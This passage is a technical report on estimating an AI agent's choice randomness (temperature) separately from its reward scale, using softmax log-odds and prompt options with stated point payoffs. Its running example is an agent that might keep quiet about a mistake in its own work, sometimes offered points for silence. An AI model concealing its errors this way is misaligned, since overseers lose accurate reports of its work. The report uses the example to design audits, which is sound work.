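# Whether payoffs stated in a prompt can fix the scale of an AI agent's reward

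## Why choices alone do not reveal an agent's temperature

Researchers often infer what an AI agent values from its choices. Many agents, including language models, choose partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Estimating what such an agent values therefore also requires estimating how random its choices are, a quantity usually called temperature. Choices alone are not enough to determine both. One proposed solution is to include in the prompt an option with a stated value, in points or dollars, and measure the agent's other choices against it. This works only if the agent values the points or dollars in a known and stable way.

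Suppose an agent can either report a mistake in its own work or keep quiet about it. It reports 88 times in 100 before an update and 73 times in 100 afterward. The update may have made the agent more erratic, or the agent may be as steady as before but care less about the difference between reporting and silence. Both explanations fit the percentages equally well, but they call for different repairs.

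### The softmax rule and log-odds

The standard model of partly random choice gives every option a number, its reward, and makes options with higher rewards more likely without making them certain. Its name is the softmax rule, or the Boltzmann rule. For two options with rewards r(X) and r(Y), the probability of choosing X is

P(X) = exp(r(X)/τ) / (exp(r(X)/τ) + exp(r(Y)/τ))

where τ is the temperature. Near zero, the agent almost always takes the better option. At a very high temperature it might as well toss a coin. (Many papers write β for 1/τ and call it inverse temperature or rationality.)

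The rule becomes much easier to handle in log-odds: the logarithm of the probability of choosing one option divided by the probability of choosing the other. The exponentials cancel and leave

log(P(X)/P(Y)) = (r(X) − r(Y)) / τ

An even split has log-odds of 0. A split of 88 to 12 has log-odds of about 2, and 73 to 27 has log-odds of about 1, so the update halved the agent's log-odds.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) justifies the softmax rule by deriving it from a few requirements, chiefly that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their rewards, regardless of the other options available, and that better options are chosen more often. With three or more options, these requirements force the exponential form, by an argument that goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. With only two, any increasing function of the difference would satisfy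 them. Softmax also results if the agent adds an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution to each reward and chooses the option with the highest total. In that case, τ sets the size of the errors.

The rule also fails in known cases. Pitis gives an example with eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases because there are ten of them. Deliberate exploration is also a problem. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, the rule describes an inability to optimise the true reward and is not itself a model of learning, so an agent that sometimes tries Y to find out about it would look noisy.

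### The scale ambiguity

Suppose the rule holds exactly. Multiply every reward by some positive number c, and multiply the temperature by c as well. The log-odds become

(c·r(X) − c·r(Y)) / (c·τ) = (r(X) − r(Y)) / τ

which is what they were before. Every choice probability stays where it was, for any c and any number of options. This is the scale ambiguity, and it leaves the opening case wide open:

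| | Reward gap, X over Y | Temperature | Log-odds | Chooses X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| After: more random | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| After: cares less | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| After: cares more, and far more random | 6 | 6 | 1 | 73% |

The last row shows that an agent can come to care three times as much about honest reporting and still report honestly less often.

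Adding options helps only up to a point, because it reveals the ratios between reward gaps but not their sizes. If the agent picks X over Y with log-odds of 2 and X over Z with log-odds of 4, then the gap between X and Z is twice the gap between X and Y, as long as the same temperature governs both choices. If the update had halved the log-odds for X against Y and left every other pair alone, the natural conclusion would be that something specific to reporting mistakes had changed. But the choices would also fit a doubled temperature if all the other gaps had doubled, although that would be a strange coincidence.

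If the randomness in choices can differ from pair to pair, the choices do not reveal even the ratios between reward differences. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who attend closely to some comparisons and barely to others, so that each pair has its own multiplier on the reward difference. Any rewards in the right order will then reproduce the data, given suitable multipliers. If people may also lean towards a default answer, the choices do not reveal the order either. According to the paper, the usual remedies of a prior over rewards, a larger reward model or more passively collected samples will not help, because the competing explanations fit every possible sample equally well.

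### What the formal results establish

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, and researchers in the field have worked out how much unlimited data could reveal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) study an agent that acts over many steps by the softmax rule at a given temperature. They prove that its behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. Potential shaping adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it, suitably discounted, when the agent leaves. S'-redistribution moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. In a single choice with nothing to follow, the only change still possible is adding the same constant to every option's reward, which leaves the differences between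 rewards unchanged.

Neither change alters the ranking of courses of action, at least in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this ranking is no longer guaranteed to stay the same when the learned reward is used in an environment where actions have different consequences. If the reward is used only in the original environment and the temperature is known, the remaining ambiguity is harmless.

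The randomness in an agent's choices reveals how strongly it prefers one option to another. An agent that always picks X over Y reveals only that it ranks X higher, whereas an agent that picks X 88% of the time also reveals by how much, in units of its temperature. Skalse and colleagues make this point about noisy and noiseless comparisons, and add that the inference depends very heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

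When an agent's temperature is unknown, its choices do not determine the scale of its payoffs. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study this problem for an observer of a two-player zero-sum game in which each player chooses by a softmax rule. Multiplying the payoff parameters and the temperature by the same number leaves the predicted play unchanged, so the observer cannot distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless player with a lot at stake. They also prove that the observer can recover both the payoffs and the temperature if the overall size of the payoff parameters is known from a source other than the choices, provided that the features that make up the payoffs vary enough to be told apart and the players are not choosing uniformly at random.

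Many purposes don't require knowing the temperature. Skalse and Abate show that an analyst who assumes the wrong temperature recovers the right reward multiplied by a positive constant, so every ranking of policies is still correct. No other mistake in the softmax model preserves the ranking. The temperature matters when an analyst wants to know its value, as in the opening case, or to compare how much an agent cares from one month to the next. Pitis calls any claim about the right temperature vacuous until someone fixes the reward scale.

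Analysts usually fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models from pairwise comparisons, makes its reward weights sum to one, after which each set of choices corresponds to exactly one temperature. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fixes the ends of the utility scale instead. These conventions are statistically sound and make the estimates unique, but they cannot show which diagnosis of the updated agent is correct, because the diagnosis depends on which convention the analyst chose before looking at the data. If the gap between X and Y is set at 1, the fitted temperature rises from 0.5 to 1, and the agent appears to have become noisier. If the temperature is set at 1, as people training reward models on human comparisons commonly do, the gap falls from 2 to 1, and the agent appears to care less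 about the difference between X and Y.

### Operative reward

"Reward" already has several meanings in AI, so this report calls the rewards in these formulas operative rewards. Operative reward is the quantity whose differences between options, divided by the temperature, account for the agent's choices. It is defined by the agent's behaviour, and the agent may or may not compute or store any such number.

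Operative reward can differ from the reward used in training, which is the score that a training process used to adjust the model. That score shaped the agent, but the agent may not be pursuing it now. Operative reward can also differ from a stated payoff, which is the value a prompt gives for an option, and from the model's description of its own goals, which is just more output. In the running example, training may have scored user satisfaction, the prompt may list ten points for each honest report, and the model's answer to a question about its goals may put honesty first. The operative reward gap between reporting and silence is still whatever number gives a log-odds of 1 when divided by τ.

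An agent may not have a stable temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models ranked the assets consistently and almost never preferred a plainly worse one. Yet moving an option to a different place in the menu could change how much a model seemed to value it, and adding a third asset that was strictly worse could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two to the other. This makes temperature hard to measure, because log-odds measure the strength of preferences, which was less stable than their order.

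### Two temperatures

Language models have a setting that is also called temperature, which causes confusion. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, which machine learning researchers call a logit. The software divides the scores by the sampling temperature, T, and applies softmax to get the probabilities from which it draws the token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) warns readers from economics that "logit" in their field refers to the choice probabilities that softmax produces.

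When the model answers with a single token, A or B, the log-odds of A are the difference between the two scores divided by T. This has the same form as the choice rule above, and Buchanan and Foster prove that it matches the economists' random-error model exactly. Knowing T still does not reveal the agent's temperature, because the scores are not rewards. Buchanan and Foster treat each score as a utility multiplied by a scale factor, plus a constant that cancels, so the scale factor and T affect choices only through their ratio. Suppose T stays at 1 and the difference in scores falls from 2 to 1 after the update. An engineer with full access to the weights could read off these numbers and still not know whether the utility gap or the scale factor shrank.

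A change in T is worth ruling out first as an explanation for the drop, because raising T from 1 to 2 would have lowered single-token reports from 88% to 73% even if the model had not changed.

For single-token answers, then, doubling T doubles τ, whatever units τ is in. When a model writes out its reasoning before choosing, T also affects every token of that reasoning, so τ need not be proportional to T. Helzner varied the sampling temperature of two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimated how sensitive their choices were to expected utility (an inverse temperature) on insurance claims and on bets about urns. The data supported a structured effect in only two of the four combinations of model and task. Four combinations are not many, and the study may have missed an effect in the other two, but the result is a reason to measure τ rather than infer it from the sampling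 temperature.

### An option of declared value

The missing scale has to come from outside the choices, so the obvious approach is to supply it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes doing this with human subjects by giving them a known reward function, collecting their feedback under it, and fitting the temperature to that feedback. For a language model, the prompt can include a reference option with a stated payoff of, say, ten points. Suppose ten points correspond to the same known amount of operative reward before and after the update. Then any change in how the agent trades points against points must be a change in temperature, and any change in its choices about reporting mistakes that temperature doesn't explain is a change in how much it cares about reporting them.

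Calculating the agent's temperature requires knowing how much the ten points stated in the prompt are worth to the agent. The person who wrote the prompt can assign the points any value in their own analysis, but that doesn't determine whether the agent pursues them or reads the number as one more detail of the scene.

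## Estimating temperature against options of stated value

To measure an agent's temperature in points, an experimenter can start with choices where only points are at stake, such as "Option A pays 12 points. Option B pays 7 points. Which do you choose?" A steady agent reliably takes the larger payoff even when the difference is a single point. The more erratic the agent, the larger the difference it needs to choose reliably, so the size of that difference measures its randomness.

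### The procedure

The experimenter first writes pairs of options that differ only in their stated payoffs. Both payoffs should be certain. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse, so a model may prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 10, and its choices between the two would reflect both its attitude to risk and its randomness.

Next, the experimenter varies the difference between the payoffs. Very easy pairs give little information, because the estimated log-odds are imprecise when the agent almost always makes the same choice. If it takes the larger payoff 98 times in 100, the standard error is about 0.7, compared with 0.2 if it takes each payoff half the time. Pairs with equal payoffs give no information about the slope, so most of the trials should use differences at which the agent prefers the larger payoff but still sometimes takes the smaller.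 A short pilot run can find these differences.

Each pair has to appear in both orders, because a model may favour an option for its position. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the larger payoff would be 2 without this bias, and the bias adds 1 when the larger payoff comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second. The agent then takes the larger payoff 95% of the time in one order and 73% in the other. Averaging the two log-odds recovers the original 2, whereas averaging the percentages gives 84%, which is log-odds of only 1.7.

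Finally, the experimenter fits a straight line to the log-odds:

log(P(first)/P(second)) = a + b · (m(first) − m(second))

Here m is an option's stated payoff, a is the lean towards the first position, and b is the slope, the change in log-odds per point. Logistic regression estimates a and b directly from the individual choices. With a slope of 0.4 and no lean, the agent takes the better option 60% of the time when the payoffs differ by 1 point, 88% when they differ by 5, and 98% when they differ by 10.

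### What the slope measures

Suppose that every additional point adds the same amount of operative reward, κ. An option that pays m points then has an operative reward of κm, plus a constant that both options share. Putting this into the softmax rule gives

log(P(X)/P(Y)) = κ · (m(X) − m(Y)) / τ

so the slope is b = κ/τ. That is one equation with two unknowns. An analyst who reports the temperature as 1/b has assumed that κ is 1, whether or not they noticed.

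With a slope b of 0.4 per point, the temperature 1/b is 2.5 points, so a difference of 2.5 points moves the log-odds by 1, enough to turn an even split into 73 to 27. The temperature is also 2.5 units of operative reward only if a point is worth one unit to the agent. If a point is worth 0.2 units, τ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The agent would make exactly the same choices in either case, so it is safer to report "2.5 points" than "2.5".

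### Prices that need no conversion factor

Some questions can be answered in points without knowing κ or τ. Return to the agent that can report a mistake in its work or keep quiet about it, and let the prompt offer m points for keeping quiet. If the points simply add to whatever reward silence already has, the log-odds of reporting are

(Δ − κm) / τ

where Δ is the operative reward of reporting minus that of silence. The agent splits evenly when the top of this fraction is zero, at m = Δ/κ. This is the indifference point, and the temperature has dropped out of it. An agent with log-odds of 2.0 for reporting when silence pays nothing, and a slope of 0.4 per point, becomes indifferent at 5 points. Reporting is worth 5 points more to it than silence, however erratic it is.

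The temperature still affects how many trials it takes to find the indifference point, because a noisier agent's log-odds cross zero at a shallower slope. Position bias matters more. If it adds 0.8 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first, the experimenter finds an indifference point of 7 points when reporting is listed first and 3 points when it is listed second. Averaging the two results removes the bias and gives 5 points.

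Economists call this price "willingness to pay" when it is measured in money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates it by fitting a softmax model to language models' choices, mostly at a sampling temperature of 0. As a check, the paper repeats the experiment ten times at 0.7. The prices from the original runs were generally representative of those at 0.7, as expected, since temperature cancels out of the price. However, the spread across the ten runs depended heavily on the language model.

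An option's value in points still depends on how much the agent cares about both the option and the points. An agent that cares very little about points has a very small κ, so it will need an enormous number of them to keep quiet about even a mistake that it barely minds hiding. If κ is zero, no number of points will be enough, and there is no indifference point.

### Comparing two audits

Suppose an auditor measures the agent before and after an update. At the first audit, the log-odds of reporting over staying silent are 2.0 with no points on offer, and the slope in the points-only choices is 0.4. The table gives three possible results for the later audit and what the auditor would conclude from each if a point were still worth as much to the agent as before.

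| | Log-odds for reporting | Slope per point | Temperature, in points | Reward gap, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5 | |
| Later audit | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | Temperature doubled |
| Later audit | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Reward gap halved |
| Later audit | 2.0 | 0.2 | 5 | 10 | Both doubled |

When the log-odds for reporting fall to 1.0, the slope can be used to tell the two diagnoses apart. If the slope has also halved, the agent has become more erratic about both points and reporting. If the slope is still 0.4, the agent is as steady as before but cares less about reporting.

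To see what this reasoning assumes, write the earlier audit's values with a subscript 1 and the later audit's with a subscript 2. Then

τ₂/τ₁ = (b₁/b₂) · (κ₂/κ₁)

and the change in the reward gap is the change in log-odds multiplied by the change in temperature. The conversion factor enters only as a ratio. A point may be worth 0.2 units of operative reward or 20, and the auditor need not know which, provided that it is worth the same at both audits. Comparison over time therefore needs a constant κ and not a known one, a much weaker requirement than the one for stating τ in units of operative reward.

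The method can still fail. In the last row, the log-odds for reporting stay at 2.0 while the slope falls to 0.2. The agent may simply care half as much about points, which would halve the slope without affecting the choice between reporting and silence, where no points are at stake. But the auditor would conclude that the agent had become twice as random and, by coincidence, twice as attached to honest reporting. If the log-odds for a dozen other choices without points had also stayed the same, reduced interest in points would be a much simpler explanation.

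This method cannot detect a change that shrinks all the agent's rewards by the same factor. If the agent cares half as much about reporting, points and every other outcome while τ stays the same, the log-odds fall to 1.0 and the slope to 0.2. Using the table, we would wrongly infer that the temperature had doubled. Adding more reference options does not resolve this scale ambiguity if their operative rewards shrink too.

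Sampling error makes these estimates uncertain. If the agent reported 88 times in 100 at the first audit and 73 times in 100 at the later one, the fall in log-odds is 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 1.75. The slopes are also estimated with error, and both errors add uncertainty to the estimated change in the reward gap.

### Earlier work with a known reward

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimate a person's inverse temperature from feedback given under a known reward, choosing the value that makes the feedback most probable. The setting is a grid of coloured cells, where the reward depends on the colours. The feedback can be a demonstrated route, a choice between two routes, or the moment when the person would stop a robot. The experimenters then use the fitted value to infer a reward function they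 do not know.

In simulations, five pieces of feedback for each of four calibration rewards were enough to fit the inverse temperature. Inference with the fitted value did about as well as inference with the true one, and much better than inference with a default of 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave both demonstrations and comparisons. Fitting the temperature helped with the demonstrations, for which the controls were deliberately slippery, but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

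The simulations also showed that underestimating how random a person is does more harm than overestimating it. A robot that expects few mistakes treats each one as strong evidence against the true reward. Skalse and Abate, by contrast, proved that a wrong temperature only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. The results probably differ because the proof concerns unlimited data and rewards of any size, while the simulated robot had five pieces of feedback and a fixed grid of 1,000 candidate reward functions.

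The calibration assumes, first, that the person adopts the assigned reward exactly, so that κ is 1 and nothing else affects the choice, and second, that the temperature measured under the assigned reward still holds under the unknown one. Ghosal and colleagues state the first assumption explicitly, writing that one can "incept" a reward function into a person's head, and they leave open how to estimate the temperature where that is difficult. They examined the second in simulated people with systematic biases. The fitted value was nearly the same across rewards for short-sighted people, but it varied considerably more for people who overrated the chances of good outcomes. An auditor of language models also risks measuring a temperature that doesn't carry over, because an agent may choose consistently when it compares numbers but erratically when it weighs honesty against convenience.

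Repeated inverse reinforcement learning also adds a known reward to an unknown one, but it assumes that people make no mistakes. Its forerunner, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), used no known reward. The observer could watch an optimal agent in as many environments as they liked, but could still recover the reward function only up to its scale and an added constant. Amin and Singh remark that an agent behaves the same whether its reward is in dollars or cents. They therefore rescaled every reward function to run from 0 to 1.

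A year later, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) removed the ambiguity of scale. In its model, an observer wants to learn a person's intrinsic reward θ, which stays the same across tasks. Each task adds a known reward R, and the person maximises θ + R. In every state the person either stays, collecting that state's reward repeatedly, or leaves for a reference state worth zero. Staying shows that θ + R is at least zero in that state, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. The observer then adjusts R and asks again, halving the range of possible values each time. If θ lies between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow it to an interval about 0.002 wide, for all the states at once. Only an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice, remains unknown.

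This search for indifference points recovers the intrinsic reward in the right units because the person in the model adds R to θ one for one. If the person counted each unit of task reward as κ units, the same search would converge to θ/κ, the ratio from the previous section. The search also relies on perfect choice, since one mistake sends it permanently into the wrong half of the range. An experimenter working with a language model therefore has to ask each question many times and estimate where the choices split evenly.

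### Fixing the ends of the utility scale

Helzner measures temperature without a stated payoff of known worth. He measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. His measure is a sensitivity, α, which multiplies expected utility in the softmax rule and so equals 1/τ on his utility scale. That scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome in the experiment to 1 for the best.

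This convention removes the scale ambiguity. Helzner proves that if the expected utilities are given, and at least one menu contains options with different expected utilities, the choice probabilities determine α exactly. He also proves a stronger result for lotteries whose probabilities the experimenter states. If the utilities of the best and worst outcomes are fixed, the lotteries are varied enough, and the menus overlap, choices among the lotteries determine both α and the utilities of the outcomes in between.

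A method that works with unlimited data may help little with fifty choices. In Helzner's simulations, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with 25 choices among lotteries narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1% and brought no detectable gain in the precision of α. Doubling the ordinary choices from 25 to 50 cut the error in α by 27%. This is a reason for auditors to increase the number of trials before introducing choices among lotteries.

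Estimates of α are comparable only within one experimental design, because the unit of utility is the distance between that design's worst and best outcomes. Suppose a set of bets pays between $0 and $3, and the agent's utility is proportional to money. Adding one bet with a $100 prize shrinks the difference between $0 and $3 from the whole scale to 0.03 of it, so α must rise about 33-fold to describe the same choices among the old bets, even though the agent is no steadier than before. Even within one design, α depends on the choice model being right, because an agent that consistently pursues something other than expected utility can come out with a low α and look noisy.

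Helzner's experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this method. In the insurance task, the models chose which claims to send for investigation, and neither, one or both of two investigators could agree that the claim deserved it. In the urn task, they chose among bets that paid from $0 to $3, some on urns with unclear contents. Each task had 30 items, which appeared in menus of two to four. At each of five sampling temperatures, a model faced about 100 menus in three different orders, for a total of about 300 choices. The temperatures ran from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude, the maximum its interface allows.

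| | Change in α per unit of sampling temperature | 90% interval | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o became less sensitive to expected utility at higher sampling temperatures in both tasks, and this result held under three alternative priors for α. Claude's estimates went up and down with no clear trend. Temperature could still affect Claude's sensitivity, since Helzner calculates that his design could reliably have detected only a decline of about 36 or more in the insurance task, where GPT-4o's decline was about 25. The probability that GPT-4o's decline in that task was steeper than Claude's is 0.82, which is suggestive at best.

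It is also unclear which part of the process the sampling temperature affected, because it applied both when each model wrote an assessment of every claim or bet and when the model then chose among the assessments. A separate OpenAI model turned the assessments into the numbers from which Helzner estimated beliefs, so his α describes all of these steps together. An experiment with stated payoffs is simpler in this respect because the prompt gives the number of points, so there are no beliefs to estimate.

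### When choices never vary

An agent that always takes the larger payoff has no measurable slope. Suppose it does so in all 50 choices between options that are 5 points apart. A steeper slope always makes this record more probable, so the best-fitting slope is infinite. (Statisticians call this complete separation.) Helzner notes the same problem for α and handles it with a prior, which makes the estimate finite but heavily dependent on the prior. We can still conclude from the 50 choices, with 95% confidence, that the agent takes the larger payoff at least 94% of the time, so the slope is at least about 0.55 per point and the temperature at most about 1.8 points.

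With language models this is likely to come up often, because a capable model can tell that 12 is more than 11 as easily as that 12 is more than 7. Making the differences smaller may not help. The experimenter can instead attach the points to the choice being studied, as with the points offered for silence above, and estimate the slope from that choice. The agent then has a trade-off to weigh, and the experimenter no longer has to assume that the same temperature applies to arithmetic and honesty. But this method assumes that the points add to the reward of silence without changing what silence means to the agent, and points for hiding a mistake might look like a bribe.

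Raising the sampling temperature does not always make a model's choices more varied. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) includes a task in which a model following its instructions exactly would play the less likely of two actions about 17% of the time. As the sampling temperature rose, the open-weight model Qwen3.8 increased its use of that action from 1.6% to 19.8%. Gemma 4, another open-weight model, never played it at any setting tested.

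### Log-odds from token probabilities

When answers are one token long and the experimenter can see the model's token probabilities, it is better to calculate the log-odds from those probabilities than to estimate them from sampled answers. This works even when sampling would produce the same answer every time. For example, a model that puts 99.99% of its probability on A and 0.01% on B has log-odds of 9.2 for A. An experimenter would need tens of thousands of sampled answers to estimate that well.

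*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) shows how poorly a model's answers alone can reflect changes in its probabilities. Suppose a model choosing between two brands of diapers, Pampers and Huggies, always gives the more probable answer. If a price cut raises the probability of Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51, the answer changes from Huggies to Pampers, although the log-odds rise by only 0.08. If the cut raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.49, the answer is still Huggies, although the log-odds rise by more than 4.5.

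The average of these probabilities over many runs provably equals the share of sampled choices if the sampling temperature is 1 and the software leaves out no tokens. The probabilities also vary less from run to run than the sampled choices do. In a study of simulated consumers, they gave sufficiently accurate estimates of price sensitivity with about a twentieth of the computation.

The proof also covers longer answers, with the probabilities taken at the first token that settles the choice. A single run is not enough for these answers, because the text the model has already written changes those probabilities. The result also depends on whether the experimenter averages probabilities or log-odds across runs. If one line of reasoning leads to a 99% probability of A and another to 50%, the average probability is 74.5%, which gives log-odds of 1.1, while the average of the two log-odds is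 2.3. The average probability describes how often the model will choose A. Neither log-odds figure has to change linearly with the stated payoff.

Companies often hide these internal scores. Buchanan and Foster read them directly from open-weight models. For the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they sampled repeatedly instead, as one would with human subjects.

For one-token answers, τ is proportional to the sampling temperature, T, so the slope should be proportional to 1/T. If a model has a slope of 0.4 per point at T = 1, its slope should be 0.8 at T = 0.5 and 0.2 at T = 2. Its temperature in points, 2.5 at T = 1, should be 1.25 at T = 0.5 and 5 at T = 2. Indifference points should not change. The relation holds even if the model gives some probability to tokens other than A and B, because those tokens don't affect the ratio of A's probability to B's.

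The one-token rule should not be expected to hold when a model writes before it chooses. In Helzner's urn task, GPT-4o's median α roughly halved, from 107 to 52, when the sampling temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.5. Under the rule it would have fallen to a fifth. At a sampling temperature of 0, α was about 110 rather than infinite, and token sampling is very unlikely to have produced that randomness. The fitted model treats as noise whatever its estimated beliefs and utilities fail to explain, which can include the order of the options, so part of a measured temperature may not come from chance.

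## How a wrong mapping distorts the estimate

An analyst who reads the temperature straight off the slope assumes that each point adds one unit of operative reward. Write f for the agent's actual mapping, so that an option paying m points has an operative reward of f(m). The agent's log-odds are then (f(m₁) − f(m₂))/τ, and an analyst who divides the stated difference by those log-odds gets

estimated τ = τ · (m₁ − m₂) / (f(m₁) − f(m₂))

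The fraction is the payoff difference stated in the prompt divided by the difference that actually motivates the agent. If the agent cares less about the points than their stated values imply, the fraction exceeds 1 and the agent looks more random than it is; if it cares more, it looks less random than it is. The worked examples below use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

### Leanings that move only the intercept

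An agent may lean towards whichever option comes first, or towards the label A over the label B. If this bias adds the same amount to the log-odds at every payoff difference, it changes the intercept a but not the slope b, so the temperature estimate is still correct. The bias produces an uneven split between options with equal payoffs. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* describes this pattern in comparisons of two stimuli, where a decision bias shifts the curves for the two presentation orders in opposite directions.

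A lean shifts the indifference point by a/b points, as in the earlier example of listing order, so the distortion grows as the slope falls. If the temperature in that example doubled while the lean stayed the same, an auditor who always listed reporting first would see the indifference point for reporting rise from 7 points to 9, although the agent's values had not changed.

Presentation order sometimes changes the slope as well, which psychophysicists call a Type B order effect. They use the slope to measure a person's sensitivity, usually as half the distance between the stimulus levels that people judge larger 25% and 75% of the time, as *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* explains. For a softmax agent comparing points, this half-distance is 1.1 times the temperature in points. The classical remedy, according to *Psychometric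 functions for temporal discrimination*, is to fit a separate curve to each order. The same precaution makes sense with a language model. If its temperature were 2 points with the reference option first and 4 points with it second, a single slope would describe neither order.

### A constant factor, or doubt about the points

If every point is worth κ units of operative reward, the formula gives an estimated temperature of τ/κ. Virk and colleagues derive the same relation for their games. The estimated temperature is the true temperature multiplied by the assumed size of the rewards and divided by their true size. They checked this in a simulation with a true temperature of 2, assuming reward sizes from a tenth of the true size to ten times it. The estimates followed the formula, which gives values from 0.2 to 20. The estimated relative weights of the different rewards were accurate throughout.

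Doubt about the promised payoffs has the same effect. Suppose the agent values points one for one but thinks the prompt's promise will be honoured only with probability q. The expected difference between two payoffs shrinks to q times the stated difference, and the estimated temperature rises from τ to τ/q. For example, an agent with a temperature of 2 chooses 12 points over 7 about 92% of the time if it fully believes the promise. If q = 0.25, it does so only about 65% of the time, and its estimated temperature is 8.

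Choices between points don't reveal this error, because the log-odds still rise in a straight line. The error shows only if something other than the numbers changes how much the agent believes them. If two wordings of the same promise produce slopes of 0.4 and 0.1, at least one of them gives a poor estimate of the temperature.

An agent's doubt is easier to spot when it grows with the size of the promised payoff. If the agent assigns a 90% chance to receiving a promised 10 points and a 50% chance to receiving a promised 15, the expected payoffs are 9 and 7.5 points. At τ = 1, the agent then chooses the larger stated payoff only 18% of the time, and the formula gives a temperature of −3.3 points, which is impossible because temperature can't be negative.

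Doubt also raises the number of promised points needed to match the value of reporting, if the agent doubts that the points will arrive but not what reporting will lead to. If reporting is worth 5 points that are certain to arrive, an agent with q = 0.25 becomes indifferent at 20 promised points. The agent would need that many promised points to give up reporting, but the number overstates how much it cares about reporting. The ratio between the numbers for two such options is still right, because doubt multiplies both by the same factor.

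### Diminishing value

An agent's reward may rise less with each additional point, as with the square-root mapping f(m) = √m. In each of the three pairs below, the payoffs differ by 3 points and the temperature is 1.

| Payoffs | Difference in operative reward | Takes the larger | Estimated temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1.00 | 73% | 3 |
| 25 and 28 | 0.29 | 57% | 10.3 |
| 100 and 103 | 0.15 | 54% | 20.1 |

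For this mapping, the formula simplifies to τ · (√m₁ + √m₂), so the estimate grows with the payoffs even though the agent is equally steady throughout. In the data, the error appears as weaker preferences at higher payoffs for the same stated difference. An experimenter who uses only one payoff level won't see it.

More generally, if operative reward grows as m to the power 1 − γ, with γ between 0 and 1, multiplying both payoffs by k multiplies the estimate by k to the power γ. When the same curve describes attitudes to gambles, economists call γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and they have found that the curve makes comparisons between people depend on the stakes. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) gives the example of Anne, with a γ of 0.8, and Bob, with a γ of 0.3 and noisier choices. Offered a sure $8 or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure sum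 60% of the time and Bob 57%, as expected given that Anne is more risk-averse. When every payoff triples, Anne takes the sure sum 62% of the time and Bob 65%. Tripling the payoffs multiplies differences in utility by about 2.2 for Bob but only about 1.25 for Anne, so his preference for the sure sum strengthens much more.

Sung and Wincelberg prove that, with the two standard families of utility curve, such reversals occur for some pairs of options even if each person has a separate noise distribution. An auditor comparing two models faces a similar problem. If the models have Anne's and Bob's curves, tripling the stated payoffs multiplies one estimated temperature by 2.4 and the other by 1.4, so which model looks steadier can depend on the payoffs the auditor chose.

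Researchers disagree about how seriously to take these reversals. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think the critics demand too much, because a very risk-averse person can be nearly indifferent between two gambles with the same worst outcome. They accept that using a single noise level for everybody causes problems. When they did this with a set of experimental choices, it compressed the estimates of risk aversion into a narrow range. Letting the noise differ between people brought the estimates mostly into line with those from other models.

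For one family of utility curves, Keffert and Schweizer defend a model that converts each gamble into the sure sum the person considers equally good, and only then adds noise. A sure 103 points is already such a sum, so in this model the noise acts on 103 itself, however curved the agent's utility is. The risk aversion that Buchanan and Foster found in language models therefore doesn't establish that sure payoffs have diminishing value for them. Only choices between sure payoffs at several levels can show whether they do.

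A curved mapping also distorts the ratios between options' values in points. With the square-root mapping, an option worth 2 units of operative reward is equivalent to 4 points and an option worth 4 units is equivalent to 16, so the second looks four times as valuable as the first when it is worth twice as much. The options are still ranked correctly.

### Payoffs judged against the range on offer

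The agent may not respond to the absolute size of a payoff at all. An influential model of this kind is contextual utility, which Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, proposed to ensure that a more risk-averse person chooses the safer option more often. It makes the noise in each choice proportional to the range of utilities on offer. Wilcox took the idea from research on perception, where listeners confused the same tones more often if the experimenter played them among a wider range of tones. For two gambles X and Y,

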